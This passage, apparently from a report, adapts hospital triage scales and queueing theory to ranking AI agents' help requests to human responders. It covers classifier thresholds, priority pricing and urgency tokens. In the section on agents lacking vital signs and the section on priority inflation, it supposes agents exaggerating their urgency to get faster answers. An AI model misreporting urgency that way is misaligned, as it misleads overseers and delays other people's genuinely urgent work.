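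Decision C sorts everyone else by expected workload. The nurse predicts how many types of resource the department will use before it can discharge, admit or transfer the patient. Two or more types mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Blood and urine tests together count as one type, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. An examination, tablets or crutches count as none.

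In decision D, the nurse checks the vital signs of patients who seemed stable. An adult with a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92% may belong in level 2. The handbook gives the example of a 28-year-old woman with abdominal pain whose last period was eight weeks ago. She would be level 3 based on the resources she is expected to need, but her heart rate is 120 and her blood pressure is low. The nurse moves her up to level 2 because she may be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy.

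The index therefore combines two scales. Levels 1 and 2 measure danger, while levels 3 to 5 mostly measure how much work a stable patient will create. The second scale helps a department send simple cases to a separate fast lane. This separation resembles the earlier split between one-minute approvals and 51-minute reviews.

The grade should depend only on the patient. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that nurses in crowded departments had begun to grade patients by how many beds were free, and that colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade patients when beds are short. The 2023 version removed wording that encouraged this. If a patient's condition changes before a doctor sees them, the nurse may raise the grade but not lower it.

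### Scales that set a maximum wait

Unlike the ESI, the Manchester Triage System, developed in Britain, specifies how soon a doctor should see each patient. As *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* explains, the nurse first picks one of 52 flowcharts according to the patient's main problem. The nurse then looks for discriminators, which are signs or symptoms that place the patient in an urgency category. Six of them recur across the flowcharts: threat to life, pain, bleeding, sudden onset, level of consciousness and temperature. Others are specific to one problem, such as persistent vomiting in a child with abdominal pain (*Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care*). The nurse can overrule the resulting category.

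The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) also starts from the main complaint. *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems*, by Ding, Park and colleagues, describes the version used in British Columbia, where nurses choose from 474 descriptions such as "Acute dizziness/vertigo, + other neurological symptoms > 6 hrs". Each description has a default level, which the nurse can adjust. Each level has a target wait and a percentage of patients the department should see within that time.

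| Grade | Manchester: maximum wait | Canadian scale: target wait | Canadian scale: share to be seen in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 98% |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 95% |
| 3 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 90% |
| 4 | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 85% |
| 5 | 240 minutes | 120 minutes | 80% |

The Canadian figures come from Ding and colleagues and are for the scale introduced in 1998. Under the scale's guidelines, they are ideals, not standards of care. The guidelines' most recent major revision appeared in October 2025, according to CAEP, the Canadian emergency physicians' association.

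The same patient can get quite different grades under different scales. Suppose a healthy adult arrives with a twisted, swollen ankle and rates the pain at 9 out of 10. Under the Manchester system, severe pain makes the case "very urgent", so a doctor should see the patient within 10 minutes unless the nurse overrules the grade. Under the ESI, the nurse checks that blood flow and sensation in the foot are normal, treats the pain with ice, elevation and perhaps a tablet, and then counts the types of resource needed. An X-ray is one type, and a splint and crutches don't count, so the patient is level 4. If the pain needs an injection, that counts as a second type and the patient is level 3.

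The two scales differ here because an ESI nurse can relieve the pain without moving the patient up the queue. The same is often possible with agents' requests. If someone can freeze a suspicious payment in a few seconds, the investigation can keep its place in the queue.

### Grading a patient over the telephone

An ambulance call-taker has to judge urgency without seeing the patient, often from a frightened bystander's account. Call-takers therefore read scripted questions from a screen, and software converts the answers into a code that determines what kind of response to send and how fast. In the widely used Medical Priority Dispatch System, the code includes a number for the type of problem and a letter for its severity.

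The call-taker's first medical questions are whether the patient is conscious and breathing. If the heart has stopped, each minute without treatment reduces the chance of survival, so the call-taker needs to send an ambulance and coach the caller through chest compressions before asking anything else. A bystander with no medical knowledge can answer both questions by looking, but the answers can be wrong. Some people gasp in the first minutes after their heart stops, and callers may report this as breathing.

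England's ambulance services sort calls into four categories. Under the standards introduced in 2017, the average response time for Category 1 calls, such as a cardiac arrest, should be 7 minutes, and nine in ten responses should take no more than 15. For Category 2, which includes strokes and most chest pain, the targets are 18 and 40 minutes. Nine in ten Category 3 calls should get a response within two hours, and nine in ten Category 4 calls within three. Setting two targets for the most serious calls is sensible, because an average alone can hide a few very long waits.

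Help requests from agents are more like these calls than like patients at a triage desk, since a responder usually reads a description of a situation they cannot see. A request form could copy the script by starting with whether harm is happening now and whether the agent can stop it.

### How often nurses choose the wrong grade

Undertriage means grading a case as less urgent than it is, and overtriage means grading it as more urgent. The largest study of both, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), covered 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. It compared each patient's ESI level with what later happened to them. For example, a level 3 patient who later needed a lifesaving treatment counted as undertriaged, and one who used fewer than two types of resource counted as overtriaged.

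Nurses misjudged the urgency of almost a third of visits, rating 3.3% too low (undertriage) and 28.9% too high (overtriage). The undertriage rate is low only because critical illness is rare. Of the patients who needed a critical intervention, nurses had placed just 65.9% in level 1 or 2. The rest included patients with strokes and septic shock. Nurses also put 61.4% of all patients in level 3, so most of the queue had the same grade.

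Measuring accuracy by hindsight tends to exaggerate the errors, because some patients got worse after triage in ways no nurse could have foreseen. The overtriage figure also depends on what counted as a resource. Specialist consultations normally count, but Sax and colleagues left them out because the records didn't capture them consistently. So a suicidal patient whom a nurse correctly placed in level 2, and who then had a blood test and saw a psychiatrist, would count as overtriaged. The study tested version 4 of the index, which the 2023 version has since replaced.

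Some of the errors followed patterns that a better process could correct. Undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals. After adjustment for other factors, undertriage was 18.5% more likely for Black patients than for White patients, and 30% more likely for people taking insulin or certain other diabetes drugs. Sax and colleagues suggest that the record system could flag such drugs to the nurse. They also cite work by Levin and others in which an electronic triage system identified more of the patients who needed admission than the ESI did.

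Nurses also disagree with each other. Researchers usually measure this with kappa, which is 0 if two sets of grades agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System*, 361 nurses graded test cases, and kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.78, both against the correct answers and against the nurses' own earlier grades. Choosing the right discriminator accounted for 77% of the variation in how well nurses set the urgency level, and choosing the right flowchart for 16%. A nurse who picks the wrong flowchart can still reach the right grade because the most important signs appear in many flowcharts. For agents' help requests, this suggests putting more effort into a few questions about harm than into a detailed list of request types.

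Accuracy figures for the Manchester system in children are worse, though the methods differ. *Pediatric emergency triage systems*, a review, describes a large validation study in which the system matched a reference scale for 34% of patients, overtriaged 54% and undertriaged 12%. The review also describes a study by Roukema and others in which the system detected 63% of emergency cases, close to the 65.9% in California.

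The lowest grades deserve checking too, because those patients wait longest. *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) discusses a comparison of three triage systems. In the least urgent grade, 0.8% of patients died in hospital under the ESI, compared with 6.3% under the Manchester system and 12.4% under a Dutch scale. The comparison was observational, and few patients may have been in the lowest grades, so the gaps might reflect differences between the hospitals as much as differences between the scales.

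### What overtriage does to the queue

In California, overtriage was almost nine times as common as undertriage. Queueing theory suggests that a lopsided ratio can be sensible. In the earlier example, a single responder is busy 80% of the time and answers urgent requests first, without interrupting the one already in progress. The table shows the effect of imperfect grading when one request in ten is truly urgent.

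| Grading | Mean wait of truly urgent requests | Mean wait of requests graded routine |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5.2 minutes | 26.1 minutes |
| A third of urgent requests graded routine, no false alarms | 11.8 minutes | 25.4 minutes |
| No urgent request missed, 40% of all requests graded urgent | 7.1 minutes | 35.3 minutes |
| No urgent request missed, 70% of all requests graded urgent | 10.9 minutes | 54.5 minutes |

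Missing a third of urgent requests more than doubles their average wait, while three false alarms for every real emergency add only about two minutes to it. Overtriage, or grading non-urgent requests as urgent, would delay urgent requests as much as missing a third of them only once about 74% of all requests were graded urgent.

This makes requests correctly graded routine wait nine minutes longer than under perfect grading when 40% of requests count as urgent. The calculation also assumes that responders keep taking the urgent grade seriously, which may not last if most alarms are false. As the share graded urgent approaches 100%, the queue becomes first come, first served again, and every request waits 24 minutes.

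### Which patient goes next

A grade affects waiting times only if the person choosing the next patient follows it. Ding and colleagues studied more than 186,000 patient visits to the four largest emergency departments in metropolitan Vancouver between April 2013 and November 2014. All four used the Canadian scale, which doesn't specify who should be seen next. When a doctor was free, the chief nurse or an administrator usually chose the next patient, occasionally with the doctor's advice.

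The choices often departed from both priority and order of arrival. When patients from levels 2 and 3 were both waiting, the next patient came from level 3 in 57.1% of cases. Since about three times as many level 3 patients arrived, this is compatible with some priority for level 2, but far from strict priority. The patient chosen was not the one who had waited longest in their level in 39.7% of level 2 choices and 52.8% of level 3 choices.

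Ding and colleagues then inferred from the choices the delay cost that would explain them. They assumed that choosers follow the generalized c-mu rule, with some randomness, and estimated how much each extra minute of waiting raised a patient's chance of being next. Priority grew with waiting time, so a level 3 patient who had waited long enough could overtake a new level 2 patient, much as under accumulating priority. But priority nearly stopped growing after about the target time, so a level 3 patient who had waited two hours had hardly more priority than one who had waited 40 minutes.

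Eric Park, a co-author, told Medical Xpress (2019) that those choosing the next patient might unconsciously prefer patients who are still within the target, since targets are hard to meet. The departments had no financial reason to do this, although the percentage of patients seen in time was public. Another possible explanation is that staff have often already looked at a patient who has waited two hours and judged them to be in little danger, for reasons the data don't record. Whatever the cause, a target can remove the pressure to help patients who have already waited past it.

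The departments also fell far short of their targets. Between 23% and 43% of level 2 patients were seen within 15 minutes, depending on the department, against a goal of 95%. The people choosing the next patient didn't seem to consider expected treatment time either, although under the c-mu rule they should. Ding and colleagues suggest involving doctors in the choice because they can better predict how long a patient will take.

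### An illustrative scale for agents' requests

The scale below adapts these ideas to agents. It is an untested illustration, and its time limits are placeholders. It combines how severe the possible harm is, whether someone can reverse it, and how much time is left. An organisation would have to define serious harm in advance, for example as payments above a set amount, exposure of personal data, damage to live systems or danger to people.

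| Grade | Criterion | Example | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm is happening, or will start or become irreversible within 20 minutes | A fault is deleting customer records | None: interrupt a responder |
| 2 | Serious harm will start or become irreversible within an hour | A suspicious payment leaves the account in 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 3 | Serious harm will start or become irreversible later the same day, or minor harm is happening now | A pricing error is adding a few cents to customers' bills | 1 hour |
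| 4 | No harm is due that day, but the agent has stopped | The agent doesn't know which time zone defines a business day | 4 hours |
| 5 | No harm is due that day, and the agent has other work | The agent wants a preference on a column heading | Next working day |

The grader starts at the top and stops at the first criterion that fits, as in the ESI. If it is unclear whether harm is serious or reversible, the grader deliberately overtriages by choosing the higher grade. Five grades are few enough for people to remember, and *An Evaluation of a Modified CTAS at an Accident and Emergency Department* cites evidence that five-level scales are more valid and reliable than three-level ones in hospitals. The California data are a reason to check whether most requests end up in the middle grade.

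A request can be dangerous without being urgent. An agent that asks permission to delete an old database is proposing something serious and irreversible, but nothing happens while the agent waits, so the request is grade 4. The request needs a careful answer from someone qualified, which may take longer. The grade should determine only how long a request can wait, and a separate rule should determine who may approve it.

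Hospitals reassess patients in the waiting room. Southern Health's *Triage Record Audit Criteria CTAS Levels I* (2024), a checklist from a Canadian health region, covers whether staff reassessed each patient on the schedule for their level. Software can do much of this for agents' requests by comparing the clock with known deadlines. The request about the suspicious payment would move from grade 2 to grade 1 when 20 minutes were left. The ESI's ban on lowering a grade makes less sense for agents, because a request should drop down the queue or leave it if the payment is cancelled or has already gone through.

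To avoid the pattern in Vancouver, the queue could rank requests in grades 2 to 5 by the share of their time limit they have used. A grade 2 request that has waited 8 minutes is at 80%, so it goes ahead of a grade 3 request that has waited 40 minutes and is at 67%. The share keeps rising past the limit, so badly overdue requests go before slightly overdue ones. This is accumulating priority with rates set by the limits. It has the same weakness in an overload, when lower grades should give way entirely but can still move ahead of higher ones.

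A maximum wait also has to match the staffing. With the single responder above, 17% of urgent requests would wait longer than the 10-minute grade 2 limit, even with perfect grading. Meeting the limit more often requires letting urgent requests interrupt other work, adding another responder or using a larger pool.

### An agent has no vital signs

A triage nurse can check a patient's account against their pulse, breathing rate and skin colour. Under the ESI, the nurse relies on the patient's report of severe pain but corroborates it by observation. But an AI agent's own description may be the only evidence of how urgent its request is, and the agent may be mistaken or may exaggerate to get a faster answer.

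Some facts can come from outside the agent. A bank's system records when a payment will leave, an access log shows whether a command affects a live service, and monitoring software counts errors. These facts could be used as measurements are in decision D, to raise a grade set too low on first impression. They are least useful for questions about what a customer meant or whether a design is acceptable, because no instrument measures those things.

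Agents' errors may also be more alike than nurses'. A second nurse may disagree with the first and catch a mistake, but copies of one agent may all misjudge the same kind of request in the same way, so asking another copy adds little.

Hospitals can check their grades against records of what patients went on to need, and an organisation with agents could similarly check its grades against records of what responders did. A grade 4 request that led a responder to stop a payment or shut down a system was probably undertriaged, and a grade 1 request that got a one-word approval was probably overtriaged. As with the California patients, the more useful measure is the share of dangerous requests that received an urgent grade, because the share of all requests graded correctly can be high even when most dangerous requests are left waiting.

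## Ranking requests with a classifier that makes mistakes

An organisation whose agents send hundreds of requests a day may have nobody free to grade them. A classifier, software that reads each request and predicts its class, can grade them in seconds without using any responder's time. It makes mistakes, as nurses do, and each mistake changes the wait for other requests as well as the misgraded one.

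### Missed requests wait longer than with no ranking

In the example of the single responder who is busy 80% of the time and finishes the current request before starting an urgent one, one request in ten is urgent. If a classifier flags 80% of the urgent requests (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the routine ones unflagged (its specificity), then out of every 100 requests it flags 8 urgent ones and, wrongly, 9 routine ones.

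The flagged requests fill 13.6% of the responder's time. By Cobham's formula, they wait 4.8/(1 − 0.136), or 5.6 minutes, and the unflagged ones wait 5.6/0.2, or 27.8 minutes. The mean wait of the truly urgent requests is therefore

0.8 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 27.8 = 10 minutes.

Urgent requests would wait an average of 5.2 minutes with perfect grading and 24 minutes with no ranking, so this classifier achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction. But the fifth of urgent requests that it misses wait almost 4 minutes longer than they would under first come, first served, because flagged requests, more than half of them routine, keep going ahead of them. These missed requests account for more than half of urgent requests' total waiting time.

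Letting flagged requests interrupt others doesn't help the urgent requests that the classifier missed, which are then interrupted themselves. The mean time to answer an urgent request falls from 16 minutes to 12.5, compared with 6.5 if the grading were perfect. Accumulating priority helps missed requests only slightly. If flagged requests gain priority four times as fast as the rest, missed requests wait 26.7 minutes instead of 27.8, while flagged ones wait 10.7 instead of 5.6. As long as flagged requests wait less than unflagged ones, the conservation law keeps the average unflagged wait above 24 minutes.

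The errors matter much less in the ten-person pool with the same utilization. Urgent requests would wait 31 seconds on average with this classifier, 16 with perfect grading and 74 with no ranking.

### Discounting a flag by its error rate

The generalized c-mu rule, which serves the class with the highest cost of further delay per minute of work, needs to know each request's class. A naive version simply trusts the classifier's label. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, replace the label's delay cost with an average over the true classes that may lie behind it. For each predicted class, their index is

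A request's ranking score is the expected cost of its next minute of delay, divided by the mean service time. The expected cost is the sum, over all true classes, of the probability of that class given the label times the cost of the next minute of delay for that class.

The responder serves the predicted class with the highest index. The index depends on the cost, calculated at the age of the oldest request with that label, and on the mean service time. Both are weighted by the probabilities that a request with that label belongs to each true class. These probabilities come from how common each class is and from the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to each true class.

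In the running example, 8 of every 17 flagged requests are urgent, and so are 2 of every 83 unflagged ones. Suppose another minute of delay costs 10 cents for every minute an urgent request has already waited, and 1 cent for every minute a routine one has. The average rate is then 5.2 cents for flagged requests and 1.2 cents for unflagged ones. An unflagged request overtakes a flagged one when it has waited 10 times as long under the naive rule, but only 4.3 times as long under the corrected rule.

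With two classes and a constant harm per minute of delay, the correction doesn't change the ranking, because both rules put flagged requests first as long as the classifier does better than chance. The correction matters when the harm per minute rises as a request waits, or when several classes are easily confused.

Lee and colleagues proved that their rule approaches the lowest possible cost as utilization nears 100%. The proof covers one responder who may interrupt work on one predicted class for another. The cost of each further minute must rise as the wait grows, and service times may depend on a request's true class but not on its other features. The scheduler must also know the arrival rates and the confusion matrix, and both must stay stable. Lee and colleagues also found that Van Mieghem's 1995 proof of the generalized c-mu rule left one crucial step unproven, and they proved it for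 a single responder under their conditions.

### A simulated test on online comments

Content moderation is a natural use for such a rule. Reviewers decide whether posts break a platform's policies, and a harmful post does more damage the longer it stays up. Lee and colleagues tested their rule on real comments from news sites, which crowd workers had labelled as toxic or not. They sorted comments that mention one of five demographic groups into ten classes, one toxic and one non-toxic for each group. The software was given the group but had to predict toxicity with a small language model.

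In simulated queues with utilization close to 100%, the corrected rule closed about 30% of the gap between the naive rule's cost and the cost achievable with perfect labels. It also beat a scheduler trained by deep reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, even after a search through 672 configurations. The advantage persisted when arrival and service rates changed during the simulation.

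Lee and colleagues used real comments and real classifier errors, but they chose the delay costs and review times instead of measuring them. For example, they assumed that toxic comments about LGBTQ people take ten times as long to review as non-toxic ones. The 30% figure depends on these choices, so a platform with different costs could gain more or less.

Their costs rise with time to reflect the growing risk that a toxic post goes viral. A platform could also predict each post's audience directly. The expected harm per minute is the probability that the post breaks the rules, times the harm per view, times the views per minute. A post that is 90% likely to break the rules and gets 2 views a minute produces an expected 1.8 harmful views a minute. One that is only 20% likely to break them but gets 500 views a minute produces 100. If both take equally long to review, the platform should review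 the second post first unless each harmful view of the first does more than 55 times as much harm.

Predicting views adds another source of error. Once most people who would see a post have seen it, further delay does little harm, but a rule that assumes the harm keeps rising will keep moving the post up the queue. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the modelled harm shouldn't grow indefinitely and restrict their argument to short periods. They also warn that a coordinated flood of toxic posts could invalidate the estimated arrival rates and confusion matrix. The same could happen with agents' requests when a new fault produces a kind of request that wasn't in the classifier's training data.

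### Worklists reordered by AI in radiology

Radiologists read scans from a worklist, usually in order of arrival, with emergencies first. Since 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised software that flags scans with signs of a time-critical condition, such as a stroke, so that a radiologist can read them sooner. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues calculated how much time such software saves.

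In their main example, one radiologist is busy 80% of the time and takes 10 minutes per scan. One scan in ten shows the disease, and the device has 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity. Without the device, every scan waits 40 minutes on average. With it, scans that show the disease wait about 36 minutes less. (The text also mentions a saving of "about an hour" at this workload, which is longer than the entire wait.)

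In the same model, unflagged scans wait about 50 minutes on average, 10 more than before. They include the 5% of diseased scans that the device missed. Healthy patients' scans wait about 4 minutes longer on average.

Thompson and colleagues assume that the radiologist drops the current scan as soon as the device flags another. They note that some radiologists prefer to finish the current scan first, which reduces the time saved from 36 minutes to about 29. The saving falls to a few minutes if the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time. Their simulations agreed with the formulas, but both rest on the same assumptions, so the agreement supports the mathematics without showing that the results hold in hospitals.

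They cite several hospital studies that found improvements in treatment after such devices arrived. In one, by Hassan and others (2021), the time from a stroke patient's arrival to the start of clot removal fell significantly. But some of the software also alerts clinicians directly, so faster treatment doesn't show how much reordering the worklist contributed. Thompson and colleagues say that most evaluations focus on diagnostic performance and leave the time saved for diseased patients unclear. Studies of the time saved should also time the unflagged scans, since a study limited to patients with the disease cannot detect the delay to everyone else.

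Their model covers a single disease, but a device that looks only for strokes delays every other dangerous finding. A classifier trained to spot suspicious payments would likewise delay an agent's request about a failing server.

### When the unflagged queue should come first

*When AI Is Not Enough*, by Cai and Zychlinski, adapts a version of the c-mu rule to radiologists who review scans already labelled by AI. Several radiologists share two queues, one for suspected positives and one for suspected negatives, and patients may leave if they wait too long. Each queue's index combines two terms. The first is the average delay and departure cost, multiplied by the review rate and divided by the rate at which patients leave. The second is a reward for every AI error that a radiologist corrects. The AI's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence of the disease determine how many errors each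 queue contains.

The suspected negatives can rank first. In one numerical example, sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and correcting a missed diagnosis earns 15 times the reward for correcting a false alarm. If 15% of patients have the disease, only 2% of the suspected negatives have it, and the suspected positives go first. If 70% of patients have it, 21% of the suspected negatives do too, and the suspected negatives go first.

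The model also includes anchoring, the influence of the AI's first opinion on the person who reviews it. Cai and Zychlinski represent it as extra time spent on scans that the AI got wrong, and this extra time can change which queue should go first. They assume that radiologists still correct every error, and they leave cases where a radiologist accepts a wrong "negative" label to future research.

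They proved that the rule is optimal in the limit where the numbers of radiologists and scans grow together, using an approximation that treats scans as a continuous flow. Under this approximation, a queue builds up only if there is more work than the staff can do, so the rule mainly helps overloaded departments decide which scans to neglect. In numerical tests where three radiologists faced almost five radiologists' worth of work, the rule did much better than the uncorrected one when the AI was moderately accurate, and about the same when the AI was nearly perfect.

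Cai and Zychlinski's measure of success, the net benefit, is a poor guide to whether a department should buy or keep an AI tool. Because the model rewards each correction, a worse classifier gives radiologists more errors to correct, and in one example the net benefit falls as sensitivity improves. They also suggest that doing without AI may be better when anchoring makes the net benefit negative. That doesn't follow, because without AI there would still be waiting costs and no rewards to offset them.

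### Choosing the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a request counts as urgent. With a lower threshold, the classifier misses fewer urgent requests but marks more routine ones as urgent. The table shows this for the running example. It assumes that the scores of urgent and routine requests follow two normal distributions with the same spread, set so that one threshold gives the 80% and 10% used above.

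| Routine requests flagged | Urgent requests flagged | Accuracy | Mean wait, flagged | Mean wait, unflagged | Mean wait, truly urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% | – | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 1% | 42% | 93% | 5.0 minutes | 25.0 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| 5% | 68% | 92% | 5.3 minutes | 26.4 minutes | 12.0 minutes |
| 10% | 80% | 89% | 5.6 minutes | 27.8 minutes | 10.0 minutes |
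| 20% | 90% | 81% | 6.1 minutes | 30.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| 30% | 95% | 72% | 6.8 minutes | 33.9 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| 50% | 98% | 55% | 8.6 minutes | 42.8 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
| All | All | 10% | 24 minutes | – | 24 minutes |

Urgent requests wait least when the classifier flags about 30% of the routine ones as urgent. Above that rate, the delay from crowding the urgent class outweighs the benefit of catching a few more urgent requests. Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern for scans, where a device that flags none or all of them saves no time.

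The best threshold depends on how busy the responder is. With the same classifier, the best threshold flags about 20% of routine requests as urgent at 50% utilization and about 45% at 95%, because an urgent request that the classifier misses waits far longer in a busy queue. If each extra minute of delay does the same harm and all requests take equally long to answer, the best threshold doesn't depend on how much worse it is to delay an urgent request than a routine one. By the conservation law, the average wait over all requests stays at 24 minutes whatever the threshold, so any change that shortens the wait for urgent requests reduces the total harm from delay.

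The table leaves out the disruption of interrupting someone or waking an engineer at night. Flagging 30% of routine requests instead of 10% raises the number of flags from 1.4 to 2.9 an hour but catches only about one more urgent request every eight hours.

A single threshold also discards information, because a request just below it waits as long as one with the lowest score. Cai and Zychlinski describe two earlier remedies. Van der Zee and Theil proposed in 1961 to put easily misclassified customers in a separate class. Argon and Ziya showed in 2009 that adding priority classes can reduce the average waiting cost, and that when waiting costs are linear, customers more likely to be urgent should go first. In the running example, adding a middle class for requests that score between the 10% and 30% thresholds cuts the mean wait for urgent requests from 8.3 minutes to 7.4.

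### Why accuracy is a poor measure

Accuracy, the share of all requests that the classifier labels correctly, is a poor basis for choosing a threshold from this table. A classifier that flags nothing is 90% accurate but saves no time. At the most accurate threshold, just over 93%, the classifier misses about half of the urgent requests, and urgent requests wait 15 minutes on average. The threshold with the shortest wait for urgent requests is only 72% accurate.

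Comparing classifiers by accuracy can also be misleading. Lee and colleagues produced 500 variants of their toxicity model and calculated the lowest delay cost each could achieve. Among variants that were 80% to 85% accurate, delay costs differed by up to 15% to 20%, and some less accurate variants had lower costs than more accurate ones. Overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on a particular class of comments. The main model was 88% accurate overall but only 55% accurate on its worst class.

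The share of flags that are correct can also be a misleading measure. If only 1% of requests were urgent instead of 10%, about 93% of this classifier's flags would be false alarms, but urgent requests would wait 9.4 minutes on average, slightly less than before. The classifier would still sort the queue well, as long as responders kept acting on its flags.

A more direct measure is the average wait of requests that responders judged urgent after answering them. Responders also see the unflagged requests, so they eventually find the ones the classifier missed. But in an overloaded queue with strict priority, they may never reach some of those requests. The average would then leave these out, and it would look best when the classifier's mistakes do the most harm, unless the organisation also counts requests still waiting.

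## When requesters exaggerate their own urgency

Nurses and classifiers misjudge urgency by accident, but a requester that labels its own request also has an incentive to exaggerate. Under strict priority, an urgent label shortens the wait whether or not it is accurate, and by the conservation law, the time saved is added to other requesters' waits. Priority inflation occurs when many requesters exaggerate their urgency.

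The table shows the results of the two-class formula (priority without interruption) for the running example, where one request in ten is truly urgent, as requesters label more requests urgent.

| Share of requests claiming urgency | Mean wait with the label | Mean wait without it | Time saved by claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 minutes | 26.1 minutes | 20.9 minutes |
| 50% | 8.0 minutes | 40.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes |
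| 90% | 17.1 minutes | 85.7 minutes | 68.6 minutes |
| 100% | 24.0 minutes | – | – |

When half of all requests claim urgency, the truly urgent ones wait less than 3 minutes longer than they would if every label were honest. The effect on requesters who don't claim urgency is more worrying. Each false claim lengthens their wait, which gives the next requester more reason to claim urgency too. Hassin and Haviv, in *To Queue or Not to Queue*, call this kind of situation "follow the crowd" and prove that it holds for buying priority when urgent requests can interrupt others. Overtriage by a nurse doesn't create this feedback.

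Once every requester claims urgency, all requests wait 24 minutes, the same as with no priority rule. Urgent requests then wait more than four times as long as they would under honest labels. No requester can fix this alone, because one that went back to an honest routine label would wait two hours on average.

### Why unchecked claims carry no information

If requesters can exaggerate without penalty and each wants to be first, each does best to label its request "urgent", whether or not it is. A responder therefore learns nothing from the label. If 10% of requests are truly urgent, a request labeled "urgent" still has a 10% chance of being urgent. Adding more urgency levels doesn't help, because everyone would claim the top one.

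If some requesters stay honest, the urgency label keeps part of its meaning. When half of all requests claim urgency, one claim in five is true, and honest requesters who don't claim it wait 40 minutes. When 90% claim urgency, one claim in nine is true, and those honest requesters wait 86 minutes. With no priority rule, they would wait 24 minutes.

The argument assumes that the requesting agents have conflicting interests. Two agents that both try to save the same owner's time would want the more urgent question answered first, so they would have reason to label their requests truthfully. Their interests conflict when different teams share a pool of responders, or when each agent aims only to finish its own task.

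### Charging for priority

Economists usually suggest charging requesters to join the queue. *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) started this line of work with a toll that is the same whatever the urgency. In its model, each requester sees the queue and joins if the answer is worth more than the wait, ignoring the delay this causes to those who come later. Suppose each requester would wait up to an hour for an answer, and the responder is the one in the running example. Requesters then keep joining until 10 are in the system, although their combined gain is highest with a limit of 4. A toll worth 30 to 36 minutes of delay would produce that limit. The toll that raises the most revenue is worth 48 minutes and limits the system to 2, so an internal help desk run for profit would turn away too many questions.

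Naor's customers all have the same delay cost, so the toll can't sort them by urgency. Charging for priority doesn't help in that case either. In the running example, the label saves 19.2 minutes if nobody else has it and 96 minutes if everybody does. If the price is below the cost of 19.2 minutes of delay, everyone pays it and still waits 24 minutes. If it is above the cost of 96 minutes, nobody pays. For prices in between, Hassin and Haviv show that everyone buying and nobody buying are both stable outcomes, because each customer does best by doing what the others do.

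Bidding can lead the responder to handle requests in reverse order of arrival. If requesters with equal delay costs can see the queue and choose among set payments, each newcomer may pay just enough to go to the front.

Prices become useful when delay costs differ. Suppose a minute of delay costs $1 for an urgent request and 10 cents for a routine one, and everyone else is honest. The urgent label saves 20.9 minutes, worth $20.87 to an urgent request and $2.09 to a routine one. Charging extra for the label is incentive-compatible if the extra charge falls between those two amounts, meaning that each requester does best by telling the truth as long as the others do.

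Dolan (1978) proved that truth-telling is optimal if the price of priority equals the delay cost that a request imposes on others. In the example, a routine request that switches to the urgent label saves 20.9 minutes, and the other requests lose the same total. About 20.4 of those minutes fall on routine requests, at 10 cents each, and about 0.45 on urgent ones, at $1 each. The urgent label therefore costs $2.50 more. A routine requester wouldn't pay $2.50 to save $2.09, but an urgent one would. Hassin and Haviv explain that this works generally because anyone who overstates their urgency overtakes requests with higher delay costs than their own, and has to pay for that lost time at the higher rate.

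Mendelson and Whang (1990), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, extended the idea to requesters who can also decide not to ask. Each pays for all the delay its request causes others, including the delay from joining the queue at all. In the running example, an urgent request pays $14.76 and a routine one $12.26, again a difference of $2.50. The routine price is high because, at 80% utilization, one extra routine request makes other requests wait 118 minutes longer in total. If the prices discourage some requesters, the queue gets shorter and the prices must fall.

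These fixed prices work when all requests take equally long on average. Mendelson and Whang proved that when average times differ, as when approvals take one minute and reviews take 51, the charge must also depend on the time the responder actually spends. The charge is then a rate per minute, set by the declared class, plus an amount that grows with the square of the minutes used. That amount grows with the square because a longer answer delays more requests and delays each one longer.

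An agent doesn't own money, so a price changes its behaviour only if its instructions or training make it consider its owner's budget. If it ignores the price, the owner gets the bill and has a reason to correct the agent.

### A limited number of urgent claims

An organisation can instead give each team a fixed number of urgent tokens, for example 10 for every 100 requests. A team that uses a token on a routine request pays no money but has one fewer for urgent requests.

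Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a general version of this. In their first example, two people vote on a series of choices and care strongly about half of them. Asking how strongly each feels about a single tied vote would be useless, since both would say "strongly". But if each must declare a strong preference on exactly half of the votes, each does best by declaring it where it is true. As the number of linked decisions grows, the loss from dishonesty shrinks towards zero. The result requires no payments and holds even if groups of participants collude. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected the paper's definition of approximate truthfulness by loosening a bound, and found that the theorem then holds.

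The number of decisions matters because the share of requests that are urgent varies from batch to batch. A team with 10 tokens may have 13 urgent requests in one batch and 7 in the next. The table assumes that every team uses its tokens on urgent requests first and any left over on routine ones.

| Requests in each batch | Tokens | Urgent requests left without a token | Mean wait of urgent requests |
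|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 35% | 12.5 minutes |
| 100 | 10 | 12% | 7.7 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4% | 6.0 minutes |

These are best cases, because participants in Jackson and Sonnenschein's scheme make all their declarations at once. A team whose requests arrive one by one has to guess whether a more urgent one will follow. It may hoard tokens early in the month and spend the leftovers on trivial requests on the last day.

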